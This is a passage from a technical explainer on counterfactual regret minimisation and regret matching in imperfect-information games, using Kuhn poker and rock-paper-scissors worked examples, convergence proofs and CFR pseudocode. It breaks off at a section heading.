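# Counterfactual regret minimisation, regret matching and the need for opponent models

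## Games with hidden information and the idea of regret

Counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR) is an algorithm for computing strategies in games where players hold information that their opponents cannot see, such as poker. The algorithm plays the game against itself repeatedly. At each decision, it keeps a running total of how much better each available action would have done than its actual play, and favours the actions whose totals are positive. In a two-player game where one side wins exactly what the other loses, the average of all the strategies it has used approaches an equilibrium, a pair of strategies that neither player can improve on alone.

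Updating those running totals requires the values of actions that nobody took. An algorithm that controls both players can calculate these values because it knows both strategies. Against a real opponent, it has to get them another way, such as from an opponent model, which estimates how the opponent acts in each situation.

### Kuhn poker

Real poker is far too big to work through by hand. Kuhn, in *A Simplified Two-Person Poker* (1950), cut it down to two players and three cards, which later writers call jack, queen and king. Each player puts one chip in the pot (the ante) and draws one card; the third card stays face down. Player 1 then either checks, which means passing without a bet, or bets one more chip. A player who faces a bet can call, matching the chip and comparing cards, or fold, giving up the hand and the ante. Play can run in only five ways:

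| Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 1 again | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| check | check | | higher card wins 1 |
| check | bet | fold | player 2 wins 1 |
| check | bet | call | higher card wins 2 |
| bet | fold | | player 1 wins 1 |
| bet | call | | higher card wins 2 |

Nobody should call a bet with the jack, which can't win, or fold the king, which can't lose. Decisions with the queen are harder. Suppose player 1 holds the queen and checks, and player 2 bets. Folding loses 1 chip for certain. Calling wins 2 chips if player 2 has the jack and loses 2 if player 2 has the king. This decision, the queen example, is about the smallest one that still has the difficulty of real poker.

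### The game tree

Game theorists write such a game as a tree. Each point in the tree is a history, the sequence of everything that has happened so far, including any hidden cards dealt. The next event is either a player's action or a chance event with fixed probabilities, unless the game has ended. Kuhn poker starts with a chance event, the deal, which has six equally likely outcomes. Five courses of play can follow each deal, so the tree has thirty endings, each with a payoff for both players.

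Players don't see the full history, though. When player 1 holds the queen and faces a bet, player 2 could have the jack or the king, so player 1 could be in either of two histories. An information set is a set of histories that the player who has to act cannot tell apart. The 24 decision points in Kuhn poker pair up into 12 information sets, six for each player. *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information* (Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues, 2007) puts two-player limit Texas hold'em, a full-sized poker game with fixed bet sizes, at about 9.17 × 10^17 game states and 3.19 × 10^14 information sets.

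The theory behind CFR assumes perfect recall, which means that players never forget what they did or what they knew. Lanctot, Waugh and colleagues define it more formally in *Monte Carlo Sampling for Regret Minimization in Extensive Games* (2009). Under their definition, a player can always distinguish two states if they took a different action on the way there or passed through a different information set of their own. The assumption is harmless for a poker player, but it is important to the theory. Schmid points out in *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) that without it even the notion of a best reply becomes complicated, and deciding whether an equilibrium exists becomes computationally intractable in general.

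A strategy, written $\sigma_i$ for player $i$, gives a probability for each action at each of that player's information sets. These probabilities must be the same at every history in an information set, since the player can't tell which history is the true one. In Kuhn poker, each player has six information sets with two actions at each, so six numbers describe a complete strategy for either player. $\sigma$ without a subscript means the strategies of all players together, and $\sigma_{-i}$ means the strategies of everyone except player $i$.

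Once the strategies are on the table, every history $h$ has a reach probability, and it splits into one factor for chance and one for each player:

$$\pi^\sigma(h) = \pi_c(h)\,\pi_1^\sigma(h)\,\pi_2^\sigma(h)$$

In the queen example, suppose player 1 checks the queen 80% of the time and player 2, after a check, bets half the time with a jack and always with a king. The jack history has reach probability 1/6 × 0.8 × 0.5, or 1/15, and the king history has 1/6 × 0.8 × 1, or 2/15, so after a bet player 2 has the jack one time in three. Player 1's own 0.8 appears in both products and cancels. Under perfect recall, a player's own factor is always the same for every history in one of their information sets, because the player has made the same choices on the way to all of them. The information player 1 gains from the bet about the hidden card therefore depends only on chance and on player 2.

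Multiplying each ending's payoff by its reach probability and adding up gives a player's expected payoff, $u_i(\sigma)$.

### Equilibrium and exploitability

Kuhn poker is zero-sum, so whatever one player wins, the other loses. A best response is a strategy that earns as much as possible against fixed strategies of the other players, and a Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which each one is a best response to the rest. In two-player zero-sum games, an equilibrium strategy also has the best worst case, a result that goes back to John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928. A player who uses an equilibrium strategy and takes each seat equally often therefore cannot lose on average against any opponent. This guarantee does not hold in games with three or more players.

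An equilibrium strategy offers a defensive guarantee, but it can win less than possible against a weak opponent. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium is to pick each move at random a third of the time. Against an opponent who always plays rock, this only breaks even on average, while paper would win every round.

Exploitability measures how far a strategy falls short of equilibrium by how much it loses to a best response. For a pair of strategies, Lanctot and colleagues add up what each player's best response would earn against the other's strategy, giving $b_1(\sigma_2) + b_2(\sigma_1)$. At an equilibrium the two terms cancel to zero. Schmid divides the same sum by the number of players, so figures from different papers can differ by a factor of two. Poker researchers often use thousandths of a small bet (the fixed bet size of the early rounds) per hand as their unit. According to Zinkevich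 and colleagues, a player who folds every hand loses 750 on that scale.

Exploitability measures only a player's worst-case result, not how likely an opponent is to find the play that produces it. In Schmid's chess example, a strong player who loses to one particularly clever line of play has the same exploitability as a player who always resigns.

### Why backward solving fails

Chess has no hidden information, and in principle one can solve it by working backwards from the end. The procedure first labels every final position as a win, a draw or a loss. It then steps back one move, gives each position the label of the best successor for the player to move, and repeats this until the labels reach the opening. Chess is too large for anyone to finish this, but the method is sound because a position's value does not depend on how the players reached it.

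The decision in the queen example can't be solved on its own, even though it comes at the very end of the hand. Folding is worth −1. Calling is worth $2p - 2(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability that player 2 holds the jack, so calling is better whenever $p$ is above one quarter. But the rules don't determine $p$. If player 2 bets only with the king, $p$ is zero and a call loses 2. If player 2 bets with every card, $p$ is one half and a call breaks even on average. The value of the position therefore depends on player 2's betting strategy further up the tree.

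It is also circular, because how often player 2 should bet with a jack depends on how often player 1 calls with a queen, which is what we were trying to work out.

The same problem arises in rock-paper-scissors if the first player chooses secretly and the second then replies. Schmid computes the value of the second player's position for several strategies of the first. If the first player picks rock, paper and scissors with probabilities 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, the best reply is rock and the position is worth 0.4 to the second player. If the probabilities are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, the best reply is paper and the position is worth 0.1. When the three probabilities are nearly equal, a tiny shift in them can change the best reply, even though the value hardly changes.

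The best move can even depend on branches that play has already ruled out. Strass (2026) gives a small example in a university lecture, *Counterfactual Regret Minimisation*. Chance picks X or Y with equal probability. Player 1 goes left or right without seeing the result. Player 2 sees whether it was X or Y, but not what player 1 did, and then moves. Under the payoffs in this game, player 2's plan for Y influences which way player 1 prefers to go, and player 1's direction determines player 2's best move after X. So to move well after X, player 2 has to take into account what they would have done after Y.

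One solution is to ignore individual positions and treat a whole strategy as a single choice made before the deal. The game becomes a table, with a row for each complete plan of player 1 and a column for each plan of player 2. Kuhn did this, starting with 27 plans against 64 and discarding the obviously inferior ones until 8 rows and 4 columns remained. But the number of plans grows exponentially with the number of decisions, so the table for any serious poker game is far too large to use. Linear programming on a more compact description of the strategies avoids this growth, and it was the standard method before CFR. Zinkevich and colleagues note that it still needed considerable extra machinery to handle games the size of poker.

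### Regret in hindsight

CFR goes at the circularity by repetition. It starts with arbitrary strategies for both players, measures how each could have done better, adjusts, and goes round again. The measure is external regret: how much more the best single fixed strategy would have earned over all the rounds so far, given what the opponents did. Averaged over $T$ rounds,

$$R_i^T = \frac{1}{T}\max_{\sigma_i^*}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(u_i(\sigma_i^*,\sigma_{-i}^t) - u_i(\sigma^t)\Big)$$

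where $\sigma^t$ stands for the strategies that the players used in round $t$, and $\sigma_i^*$ for the alternative that player $i$ might have used in every round.

Suppose that over ten rounds of rock-paper-scissors an opponent plays rock five times, paper three times and scissors twice, while you always play rock. You lose three rounds, win two and tie the rest, for a total of −1. Playing paper every time would have scored +3, and scissors −2. External regret compares your total with that of the best single strategy used in all ten rounds, so your regret is 4, or 0.4 a round. It doesn't use the +10 you would have scored by guessing every move correctly, because that requires changing your move between rounds.

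Judging a strategy "in hindsight" means holding the opponents' strategies in each round fixed. Hart and Mas-Colell, in *A Simple Adaptive Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium* (2000), put the condition as "everything else remained unchanged". This is a bit artificial, because external regret ignores how opponents would have reacted. For example, if a poker player had called every bet from the first hand, the opponent would probably have learned to stop bluffing.

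Low regret is still a useful standard because a player can achieve it. Hart and Mas-Colell credit James Hannan with showing in 1957 that there are ways of playing that drive average external regret to zero or below in the long run, whatever the other players do. No way of playing can guarantee guessing every move correctly. In a two-player zero-sum game, low regret also leads to equilibrium. If both players' average regret is below some small number ε, their average strategies form a 2ε-equilibrium, meaning that neither player could gain more than 2ε by switching strategies.

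The formula requires $\sigma_{-i}^t$, the opponents' actual strategies. In self-play, the algorithm controls all the players, so it has every strategy and can calculate what any alternative would have earned. In live play, the opponent's strategy is unknown, and each game reveals only one path through the tree.

### From regret matching to sampled CFR

The adjustment rule came first, in 2000, when Hart and Mas-Colell published regret matching. A player using it chooses actions with probabilities proportional to the actions' positive regrets. The paper's main result concerned a version that measures regret relative to the player's most recent action. CFR uses a simpler variant from the paper's discussion section, which compares each action with the player's play as a whole. Both versions were for games in which each player makes one choice per round.

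In 2007 Zinkevich and colleagues extended the idea to game trees. Their algorithm, CFR, runs regret matching separately at every information set, using values calculated as though the player had been trying to get there. They proved that keeping these local regrets small keeps external regret small across the whole game. They ran CFR on a simplified limit hold'em that grouped similar hands and had about 1.65 × 10^12 game states, some hundred times more than any simplification solved before. The run took less than 14 days on four processors. A faster variant, CFR+, was the basis for what Strass describes as the essential solution of two-player limit hold'em in 2015.

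Plain CFR walks through the entire game tree on every iteration. In 2009 Lanctot and colleagues showed that sampling parts of the tree gives the same updates on average with much less computation per iteration. They also objected that plain CFR "requires the opponent's policy to be known". Outcome sampling, one of their sampled versions, uses observed plays of the game instead. Researchers still build on this version. For example, *Deep (Predictive) Discounted Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (2025) uses it because it can learn from sampled games without a perfect simulator.

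## Regret matching at a single decision

Regret matching is easiest to follow in a game where each player makes one choice per round.

The player keeps one running total for each action. After a round, the player works out what each action would have earned against the opponents' actual choices, subtracts what they did earn, and adds the difference to that action's total. In the next round, the player drops every action whose total is zero or negative and picks among the others with probabilities proportional to their totals:

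$$x^{t+1}(a)=\frac{\max(R^t(a),0)}{\sum_b \max(R^t(b),0)}$$

Here $R^t(a)$ is the total regret for action $a$ after $t$ rounds, and $x^{t+1}$ is the mixture, meaning the list of action probabilities, for the next round. If no total is positive, the player plays every action with equal probability.

### Three rounds of rock-paper-scissors

Let a win pay 1, a tie 0 and a loss −1. The triples in the table are in the order rock, paper, scissors.

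| Round | You | Opponent | Regrets | Totals | Next mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | rock | paper | (0, 1, 2) | (0, 1, 2) | (0, 1/3, 2/3) |
| 2 | scissors | rock | (1, 2, 0) | (1, 3, 2) | (1/6, 1/2, 1/3) |
| 3 | paper | rock | (−1, 0, −2) | (0, 3, 0) | (0, 1, 0) |

In round 1 you play rock against paper and lose 1. Paper would have tied, which is 1 better, and scissors would have won, which is 2 better. In round 2 you play scissors and lose to rock, which brings the total regrets for rock, paper and scissors to (1, 3, 2). You then win round 3 with paper, and the totals for rock and scissors fall.

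After round 3 the rule picks paper with certainty, and an opponent who knew this would play scissors. But that loss would change the regret totals to (2, 3, 1), and you would mix again.

A player who always plays the action with the largest total, a simpler rule than regret matching, can do very badly. Farina (2023), in *Learning in Games*, a lecture for an MIT course, gives an example with two actions that pay (0, 1/2) in the first round, then (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and so on. A player who starts with the first action and then follows this rule picks the wrong action every time and earns nothing, while either action alone would have earned about half a point per round. Regret matching reacts more smoothly. Once the positive totals are large, one round can shift the mixture only slightly, and if they never become large, the player has little regret.

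### Why regret shrinks against any opponent

The theory behind the rule is approachability, which David Blackwell introduced in 1956. Rigollet and Forrow (2015), in *Mathematics of Machine Learning*, describe it as a generalisation of zero-sum games in which each payoff is a vector, or list of numbers. The player wants the average payoff vector to approach a target set, whatever the opponent does.

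Blackwell's theorem reduces this long-run goal to a condition on single rounds. It applies to target sets that are closed (they include their edges) and convex (they have no dents). The player can approach such a target if and only if, for every flat boundary with the whole target on one side, the player has a mixture that keeps the expected payoff of the next round on that side, whatever the opponent does. To do so, the player finds the point of the target closest to the current average payoff, draws the boundary through that point at right angles to the line joining the two, and plays the mixture for that boundary.

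For regret, the payoff vector lists each action's regret in the round, and the target is the set of vectors with no positive entries. Replacing the positive entries of the average vector with zero gives the closest point in the target set. The difference between the two consists of the positive regrets, and Farina shows that the action probabilities in Blackwell's procedure are proportional to them, which is the regret matching rule.

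There is also a direct proof of only a few lines, which appears both in Farina's lecture and in an appendix to *Solving Games with Functional Regret Estimation* by Waugh, Morrill and colleagues (2014). It compares each action with the expected payoff of the mixture, which removes the luck of the draw. If $u^t(a)$ is what action $a$ would have earned in round $t$, the regret is

$$r^t(a)=u^t(a)-\sum_b x^t(b)\,u^t(b)$$

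Weighted by the mixture's own probabilities, these regrets always add up to zero, because a mixture earns exactly its own average. Regret matching makes the mixture proportional to the positive totals, so the new regrets weighted by the positive totals add up to zero too:

$$\sum_a \max(R^{t-1}(a),0)\;r^t(a)=0$$

After round 1 of the example, the totals are (0, 1, 2) and the mixture is (0, 1/3, 2/3). If the opponent plays rock, the mixture's expected payoff is −1/3 and the regrets are (1/3, 4/3, −2/3). Multiplying each regret by the corresponding total and adding gives 0 + 4/3 − 4/3 = 0. If the opponent plays paper, the regrets are (−5/3, −2/3, 1/3), and the sum is again zero. The same is true for scissors, so the opponent's choice affects which regrets are added, but their sum weighted by the existing positive totals is always zero.

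The rest is Pythagoras. Define a potential, the sum of the squared positive totals:

$$\Phi^t=\sum_a \max(R^t(a),0)^2$$

Replacing a negative total by zero before adding the new regret cannot make the positive part of the result smaller. Therefore

$$\Phi^t\le\sum_a\big(\max(R^{t-1}(a),0)+r^t(a)\big)^2=\Phi^{t-1}+\sum_a r^t(a)^2$$

The cross term from expanding the square is twice the sum that we have just seen is zero. With $m$ actions and payoffs that differ by at most $\Delta$, each round adds at most $m\Delta^2$ to the potential. After $T$ rounds the potential is at most $m\Delta^2T$, and no single total can exceed its square root:

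$$\max_a R^T(a)\le\Delta\sqrt{mT}$$

The largest total is the external regret before averaging, because some single action always does at least as well in hindsight as any fixed mixture. Dividing by $T$ gives an average regret of at most $\Delta\sqrt{m/T}$. In rock-paper-scissors, with $m=3$ and $\Delta=2$, this bound is about 0.035 per round after 10,000 rounds, and halving it takes four times as many rounds.

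The proof holds however the opponents choose, even if they know the rule and the current mixture, as long as they don't know which action the random draw will produce. When no total is positive, the player can use any mixture, because the cross term is zero for all of them.

A player who measures regret against the actions actually drawn, as in the table, gets the same guarantee in the long run with probability one. Hart and Mas-Colell point out that the rate for such regrets can't be improved in general. Even if the opponents always play the same mixture, chance fluctuations alone leave average errors of order $1/\sqrt{t}$ after $t$ rounds.

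The totals don't have to be exact either. Waugh and colleagues replaced them with estimates from a regression model and showed that regret still grows only like $\sqrt{T}$ if the estimated totals stay within a fixed distance of the true ones.

### Conditional and unconditional regret

Hart and Mas-Colell's main procedure, the conditional one, keeps a regret for every ordered pair of actions: how much more the player would have earned, on average, by playing $k$ every time they played $j$. With $m$ actions, that makes $m(m-1)$ numbers instead of $m$. A player whose last action was $j$ switches to $k$ with probability

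$$\frac{1}{\mu}\max(D(j,k),0)$$

where $D(j,k)$ is the regret for having played $j$ rather than $k$, and $\mu$ is a constant. Otherwise the player repeats $j$. The constant must be large enough that repeating always has some probability, a feature that Hart and Mas-Colell call inertia.

After the first two rounds of the example, your last action was scissors. Averaged over the two rounds, your regret for playing scissors is 1/2 relative to rock and 1 relative to paper. With $\mu=5$, you would switch to rock with probability 0.1 or paper with probability 0.2, and stay with scissors with probability 0.7. The unconditional rule gives rock, paper and scissors probabilities of 1/6, 1/2 and 1/3. The regrets from round 1, when you played rock, don't affect the conditional choice until you play rock again.

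Conditional regrets lead to correlated equilibrium, which Robert Aumann introduced in 1974. The definition uses an imaginary referee, who draws a combination of actions from a distribution that everyone knows and privately tells each player their own part. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if no player can gain by disobeying, given their instruction and assuming that the others obey. At a traffic light, for example, a driver who sees green does best to go because the other driver sees red. Every Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium in which the players' actions are independent.

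Hart and Mas-Colell proved that if every player follows the conditional procedure, the frequencies of the combinations of actions approach the set of correlated equilibria with probability one, though they may not converge to a single point. If we treat the past frequencies as the referee's distribution, the regret $D(j,k)$ is what a player would gain on average by playing $k$ whenever the referee said $j$. If all these regrets vanish, no player has a reason to disobey the referee.

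This result requires inertia. Without it, two players who want to pick the same one of two options may never do so. If they start with a mismatch and both switch whenever they have positive regret, they swap options every round.

The theorem also depends on what the other players do. An adversary who knows that a player is using the conditional procedure can keep that player's regrets positive. Hart and Mas-Colell give a more elaborate version that works against any opponent, but it requires the player to solve a system of equations every round.

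The paper's Theorem B guarantees only that external regret vanishes under the unconditional rule that CFR uses, but this holds whatever the other players do. If all players use the rule, their joint play approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria. This set is larger than the set of correlated equilibria because players must decide whether to follow their recommendations before seeing them. In two-player zero-sum games, low external regret for both players is enough for their average strategies to approximate a Nash equilibrium, so CFR doesn't need to track regret for each pair of actions.

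To use either procedure, a player must know their own payoff for every combination of actions (their payoff matrix) and see what the opponents did in each past round. They do not need to know the opponents' payoffs. These requirements are easy to meet in rock-paper-scissors, where anyone who sees paper knows what scissors would have earned, but hard to meet in poker, where the opponent's cards often stay hidden. Hart and Mas-Colell also outline a variant for players who see only their own payoffs.

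### Comparison with Hedge

Hedge, also called multiplicative weights, is probably the best-known alternative. It uses the same totals but makes the probabilities proportional to their exponentials:

$$x^{t+1}(a)=\frac{e^{\eta R^t(a)}}{\sum_b e^{\eta R^t(b)}}$$

The number $\eta$ is the learning rate. With a good choice of $\eta$, Hedge's regret grows like $\sqrt{T\log m}$ instead of $\sqrt{mT}$, ignoring constants. This is a big improvement with 1,000 actions, where $\sqrt{m}$ is about 32 and $\sqrt{\log m}$ is about 2.6. The improvement is much smaller with the three actions of a typical limit poker decision (fold, call or raise), where the figures are about 1.7 and 1.0.

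The difficulty is choosing $\eta$. Schmid gives the formula $\sqrt{2\log m/T}$, which requires the player to know the number of rounds, $T$, in advance. A standard workaround is to guess the number of rounds, then double the guess and start again each time play reaches it. The right learning rate also depends on the size of the payoffs. With totals of (1, 3, 2), Hedge plays paper 67% of the time if $\eta$ is 1, but 37% if $\eta$ is 0.1. Counting the payoffs in cents instead of dollars multiplies every total by 100. Regret matching still produces the same mixture, while Hedge with $\eta=1$ now plays paper practically every time.

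That sensitivity causes much more trouble in CFR than in a single game. Information sets can have very different payoff scales, and regret matching avoids having to calibrate a learning rate for each of them, as Nguyen, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) explain in *On the Convergence of Alternating Regret Matching Algorithms*. Exponentials also take longer to compute, as *A Unified View of Large-scale Zero-sum Equilibrium Computation* (2014) notes.

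Experiments have mostly favoured regret matching in large games. *Solving Imperfect-Information Games via Discounted Regret Minimization* (2018) cites earlier work that used Hedge in CFR and got better results in small games but worse results in large ones. In the paper's own experiments, NormalHedge, a relative of Hedge with no parameters, slowed convergence. Regret matching's success therefore can't be explained only by its having no parameters to tune.

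Hedge scales better with the number of actions, but not with the number of rounds. Chen and Peng (2020) proved in *Hedging in games* that when both players use plain Hedge, average regret can fall no faster than $1/\sqrt{T}$. Optimistic versions, which use a prediction of the next payoffs, have better worst-case rates, but Nguyen and colleagues cite comparisons on benchmark games in which solvers based on regret matching substantially outperformed optimistic methods.

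### Potential games

Low regret is not always enough to reach a Nash equilibrium. The clearest recent results concern potential games, in which a single function changes by exactly as much as a player's payoff whenever that player alone changes strategy. The simplest case is a game where all players receive the same payoff. Whether regret matching reaches Nash equilibria in potential games was an open question for two decades.

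The answer depends on whether negative totals are reset to zero after every round. Regret matching plus, the variant that resets them, gets within $\varepsilon$ of an equilibrium in a number of rounds at most proportional to $1/\varepsilon^4$ when players update in turn, according to *Convergence of Regret Matching in Potential Games and Constrained Optimization* by Anagnostides, Tewolde and colleagues (2025). The plain rule can be exponentially slower. The paper constructs two-player games with identical payoffs and $m$ actions each in which the plain rule takes $m^{\Omega(m)}$ rounds, meaning at least $m$ to the power of some constant times $m$, to get within $1/(2m)$ of an equilibrium.

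Negative totals cause the delay. If two actions have totals of $-R$ and $R$, and the first now yields 1 per round while the second yields 0, a player using the plain rule keeps choosing the second action for about $R$ rounds, until the first action's total reaches zero. With truncation, that total would have started at zero, and the player would begin using the first action in the next round.

The slow games repeat this trap on an ever larger scale. Their payoffs rise in steps, and to reach each new step one player has to adopt a particular new action. That action would have yielded nothing on the earlier steps, so its total regret has been falling throughout them. The wait at step $k$ is at least $(k-2)/2$ times the wait at the previous step, so the waits grow like factorials.

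Meanwhile, the average regret keeps falling at the usual $1/\sqrt{T}$ rate, and the average joint play approaches the coarse correlated equilibria as expected. In these games, the players' regret is a poor measure of how good their current strategies are.

*(Doubly) Exponential Lower Bounds for Follow the Regularized Leader in Potential Games* (Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar exponential lower bound for a broad family of methods that includes Hedge, even with learning rates that shrink over time.

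The 2025 paper left open whether the regret of regret matching plus could grow like $\sqrt{T}$ in potential games. Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana (2026), in *Self-Bounding Regret Matching+ in Potential Games and Product-Simplex Optimization*, proved that it cannot when players update in turn. Starting from zero, each player's total regret stays below $\sqrt{m-1}$ times the range of the potential function, however long they play. The proof shows that the length of the vector of totals can grow only in proportion to the payoff gained by updating, and in a potential game those gains cannot total more than the function's range. The number of rounds needed then falls from order $1/\varepsilon^4$ to $1/\varepsilon^2$, though for the ordinary version the constant depends on the course of play. The general result does not cover players who all update at once.

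## Computing counterfactual values and regrets at every information set

In rock-paper-scissors, the payoff table shows what each action would have earned. In a game tree, the payoff of an action at an information set also depends on the hidden cards, the opponent's earlier choices and what both players do afterwards. CFR combines these into one number for each action, the counterfactual value.

### The counterfactual value

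For player $i$ at information set $I$, the counterfactual value under the strategies $\sigma$ is

$$v_i(I,\sigma)=\sum_{h\in I}\pi_{-i}^\sigma(h)\sum_{z}\pi^\sigma(h,z)\,u_i(z)$$

The inner sum runs over the endings $z$ that can follow history $h$. Since $\pi^\sigma(h,z)$ is the probability of getting from $h$ to $z$, this sum is player $i$'s expected payoff from $h$ onwards. The weight in front, $\pi_{-i}^\sigma(h)$, is the reach probability of $h$ without player $i$'s own factor. For player 1, this weight is $\pi_c(h)\,\pi_2^\sigma(h)$.

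The value is called "counterfactual" because it leaves out the player's own probability of reaching information set $I$. *An Introduction to Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (Neller and Lanctot, 2013) explains that the calculation treats the player as having deliberately played to reach $I$, so the player's own earlier actions count as having probability 1.

To value a single action $a$, we change $\sigma$ so that player $i$ always takes $a$ at $I$ and leave everything else alone. The counterfactual regret for $a$ in iteration $t$ is the counterfactual value of $I$ after this change, minus its value under the strategies that the players used in that iteration.

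CFR sums these regrets over iterations to get a total, $R_i^T(I,a)$, and applies regret matching to the totals at each information set separately.

In the earlier version of the queen example, player 2 bets half of the jacks and all of the kings. The jack history has weight 1/6 × 1/2, or 1/12, and the king history has weight 1/6. Calling has a counterfactual value of 2/12 − 2/6, or −1/6, and folding has −1/12 − 1/6, or −1/4. Dividing these values by the total weight, 1/4, gives player 1's ordinary expected payoffs when facing the bet, which are −2/3 for calling and −1 for folding.

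Papers differ on where to put this weight. Zinkevich and colleagues define counterfactual utility as the ordinary expected payoff and multiply by the weight when they calculate regret. *Regret Minimization in Games and the Development of Champion Multiplayer Computer Poker-Playing* (Gibson, 2014) and *Revisiting CFR+ and Alternating Updates* (Burch, Moravcik and Schmid, 2019) include the weight in the value, as the formula above does. The regrets are the same either way, but it is easy to apply the weight twice or forget it when combining formulas from different papers.

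### Why the player's own reach probability stays out

The factors for chance and the opponent determine how much the jack history counts relative to the king history within an information set, and how much each iteration counts relative to the others. If player 2 hardly ever bets in some iteration, a bad response to a bet reduces player 1's expected payoff very little in that iteration, so the regret should also be small.

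Perfect recall makes the player's own factor the same at every history in the information set, so it gives no information about the hidden card. Including it would only change how much each iteration counts, and the change would be harmful. Suppose player 1 currently bets every queen. Player 1 then has probability zero of checking a queen and facing a bet, so including the factor would make the regrets for calling and folding zero. But player 1 might be avoiding the check only because the current plan for play after it is poor. To find out whether checking could be good, CFR has to keep improving play in situations that the player currently avoids.

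### One iteration

Each iteration starts by applying regret matching to the stored regret totals, which gives a strategy at every information set. These strategies stay fixed until the iteration ends. In the first iteration all the totals are zero, so every strategy is uniform.

Next, the algorithm goes through the whole tree. On the way down, it carries three numbers, the reach factors of player 1, player 2 and chance. Each starts at 1 and is multiplied by the probability of every move that player or chance makes. At an ending, the algorithm reads off the payoff. On the way back up, it sets each history's value to the average of the values one step further on, weighted by the probabilities of those steps.

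At each decision, the algorithm subtracts the history's value from the value of each action, multiplies the difference by the reach factors of chance and the opponent, and adds the result to the action's regret total. The histories in an information set share one set of totals, so their contributions add up to the counterfactual regret defined above. The algorithm also multiplies the current action probabilities by the player's own reach factor and adds the results to a second table, which it later uses to calculate the average strategy.

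In pseudocode, for two-player zero-sum games:

```
set regret[I][a] and strategy_sum[I][a] to 0 everywhere

repeat T times:
    for every information set I:
        strategy[I] = regret_matching(regret[I])
    walk(start, 1, 1, 1)

return strategy_sum, rescaled to add up to 1 at each I

walk(h, p1, p2, pc):        # gives player 1's expected payoff from h
    if h is an ending:
        return player 1's payoff
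    if the next event at h is chance:
        return sum over outcomes o of
               prob(o) * walk(h + o, p1, p2, pc * prob(o))

    I = the information set containing h
    for each action a:
        if player 1 acts: value[a] = walk(h + a, p1 * strategy[I][a], p2, pc)
        else:             value[a] = walk(h + a, p1, p2 * strategy[I][a], pc)
    mean = sum over a of strategy[I][a] * value[a]

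    if player 1 acts: own = p1, others = p2 * pc, sign = +1
    else:             own = p2, others = p1 * pc, sign = -1
    for each action a:
        regret[I][a]       += others * sign * (value[a] - mean)
        strategy_sum[I][a] += own * strategy[I][a]
    return mean
```

The numbers in `value` are ordinary expected payoffs from a single history. Multiplying them by `others` gives that history's contributions to the counterfactual values. The code adds to `strategy_sum` once for every history in the information set rather than once for the set. This is harmless because the player's own factor is the same at all those histories, so the repetition multiplies every entry by the same number, and the final rescaling removes it.

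Here both players' regrets come from the same pair of strategies. As Burch and colleagues describe, many programs instead update one player first, then use that player's new strategy to update the other.

Lecture notes from MIT arrange the calculation differently, which makes it easier to see what CFR needs to know about the opponent. They give each player a separate tree containing only that player's decisions and observations. One pass goes down the tree and multiplies the player's own action probabilities together. A second pass goes up and collects values. At a decision, it averages the actions' values using the current strategy. At an observation, such as the opponent's bet, it adds the branches' values without weighting them, because the payoffs the algorithm receives are already multiplied by the probabilities for chance and the opponent. The algorithm needs one such payoff for each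 action at each of the player's information sets. The program can calculate them all in self-play, but not in live play.

### Storage and cost

CFR stores a regret total and a strategy sum for each action at each information set. Kuhn poker has 12 information sets with two actions each, so CFR stores 48 numbers. It doesn't need to store the current strategy permanently because regret matching can recompute it from the regret totals.

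For a player with 30 information sets and two actions at each, regret matching on complete plans would need more than a billion regret totals, while CFR would need 60 regret totals and 60 strategy sums.

Storing the tables by information set also takes far less memory than storing them by game state. The simplified hold'em that Zinkevich and colleagues solved had about 57 million information sets, nearly 30,000 times fewer than its game states. Their program kept one tree for each player, containing only what that player could observe, and moved through the two trees in parallel without ever storing the full game tree.

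Computing time is the bigger obstacle. Sampling the tree can reduce it, and so can faster hardware. Kim (2024) rewrote the full iteration as matrix and vector operations for a graphics processor. This version ran up to about 401 times faster than the Python version in OpenSpiel, an open-source library of games and algorithms, and up to about 204 times faster than the C++ version on a larger set of games. The speedup grew with the size of the game, but the method used more memory.

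### The queen example with uniform strategies

In the first iteration of Kuhn poker, both players choose each action half the time. Suppose again that player 1 has checked a queen and player 2 has bet. Each deal has probability 1/6, and player 2 bets half the time with either the jack or the king, so the two possible histories each have weight 1/12. These weights exclude player 1's own probability of checking, which is also one half.

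| | Jack history | King history | Counterfactual value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call | 2 × 1/12 | −2 × 1/12 | 0 |
| Fold | −1 × 1/12 | −1 × 1/12 | −1/6 |
| Current mixture | 1/2 × 1/12 | −3/2 × 1/12 | −1/12 |

The regret for calling is 0 − (−1/12), or +1/12, and the regret for folding is −1/6 − (−1/12), or −1/12. Only calling has positive total regret, so player 1 always calls with the queen in the next iteration.

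The same pass through the tree also gives the value of player 1's opening move. If player 1 checks, player 2 can check, which leads to a showdown, or bet, which leads to the decision we just valued. When player 1 holds the queen, checking has a counterfactual value of −1/12 and betting has 1/6. The current mixture of the two has a value of 1/24, so the regrets are −1/8 for checking and +1/8 for betting.

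We can use these numbers to confirm that leaving out the player's own reach is correct. Suppose player 1 had checked and then called with every queen, while playing the other cards as before. Adding the regrets for checking and calling gives a gain of −1/8 + 1/12 = −1/24. Calculating the gain directly gives the same result, because checking and calling with the queen wins as much from the jack as it loses to the king, so it is worth 0, compared with 1/24 for the uniform strategy. If we had multiplied the regret for calling by player 1's current probability of checking, the sum would have been −1/12, which is wrong.

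Gibson proves that this works in every game with perfect recall. The gain from switching to another strategy is the sum of the counterfactual regrets for that strategy's actions, each weighted by how often the new strategy reaches and chooses the action. The formula doesn't use the current strategy's reach probabilities. This identity also helps prove that CFR's average strategies approach equilibrium.

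These are the first-iteration regrets for betting or calling at all 12 information sets:

| Decision | Action | Jack | Queen | King |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 opens | bet | +1/8 | +1/8 | +1/8 |
| Player 2, after a check | bet | +1/24 | +1/24 | +1/24 |
| Player 2, after a bet | call | −1/12 | +1/12 | +1/4 |
| Player 1, after a check and a bet | call | −1/12 | +1/12 | +1/4 |

The other action at each information set has the same regret with the opposite sign, because the two regrets average to zero under a uniform mixture. In the second iteration, both players therefore bet whenever nobody has bet yet. When facing a bet, they fold the jack and call with the queen or king.

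### Why always calling is not the equilibrium answer

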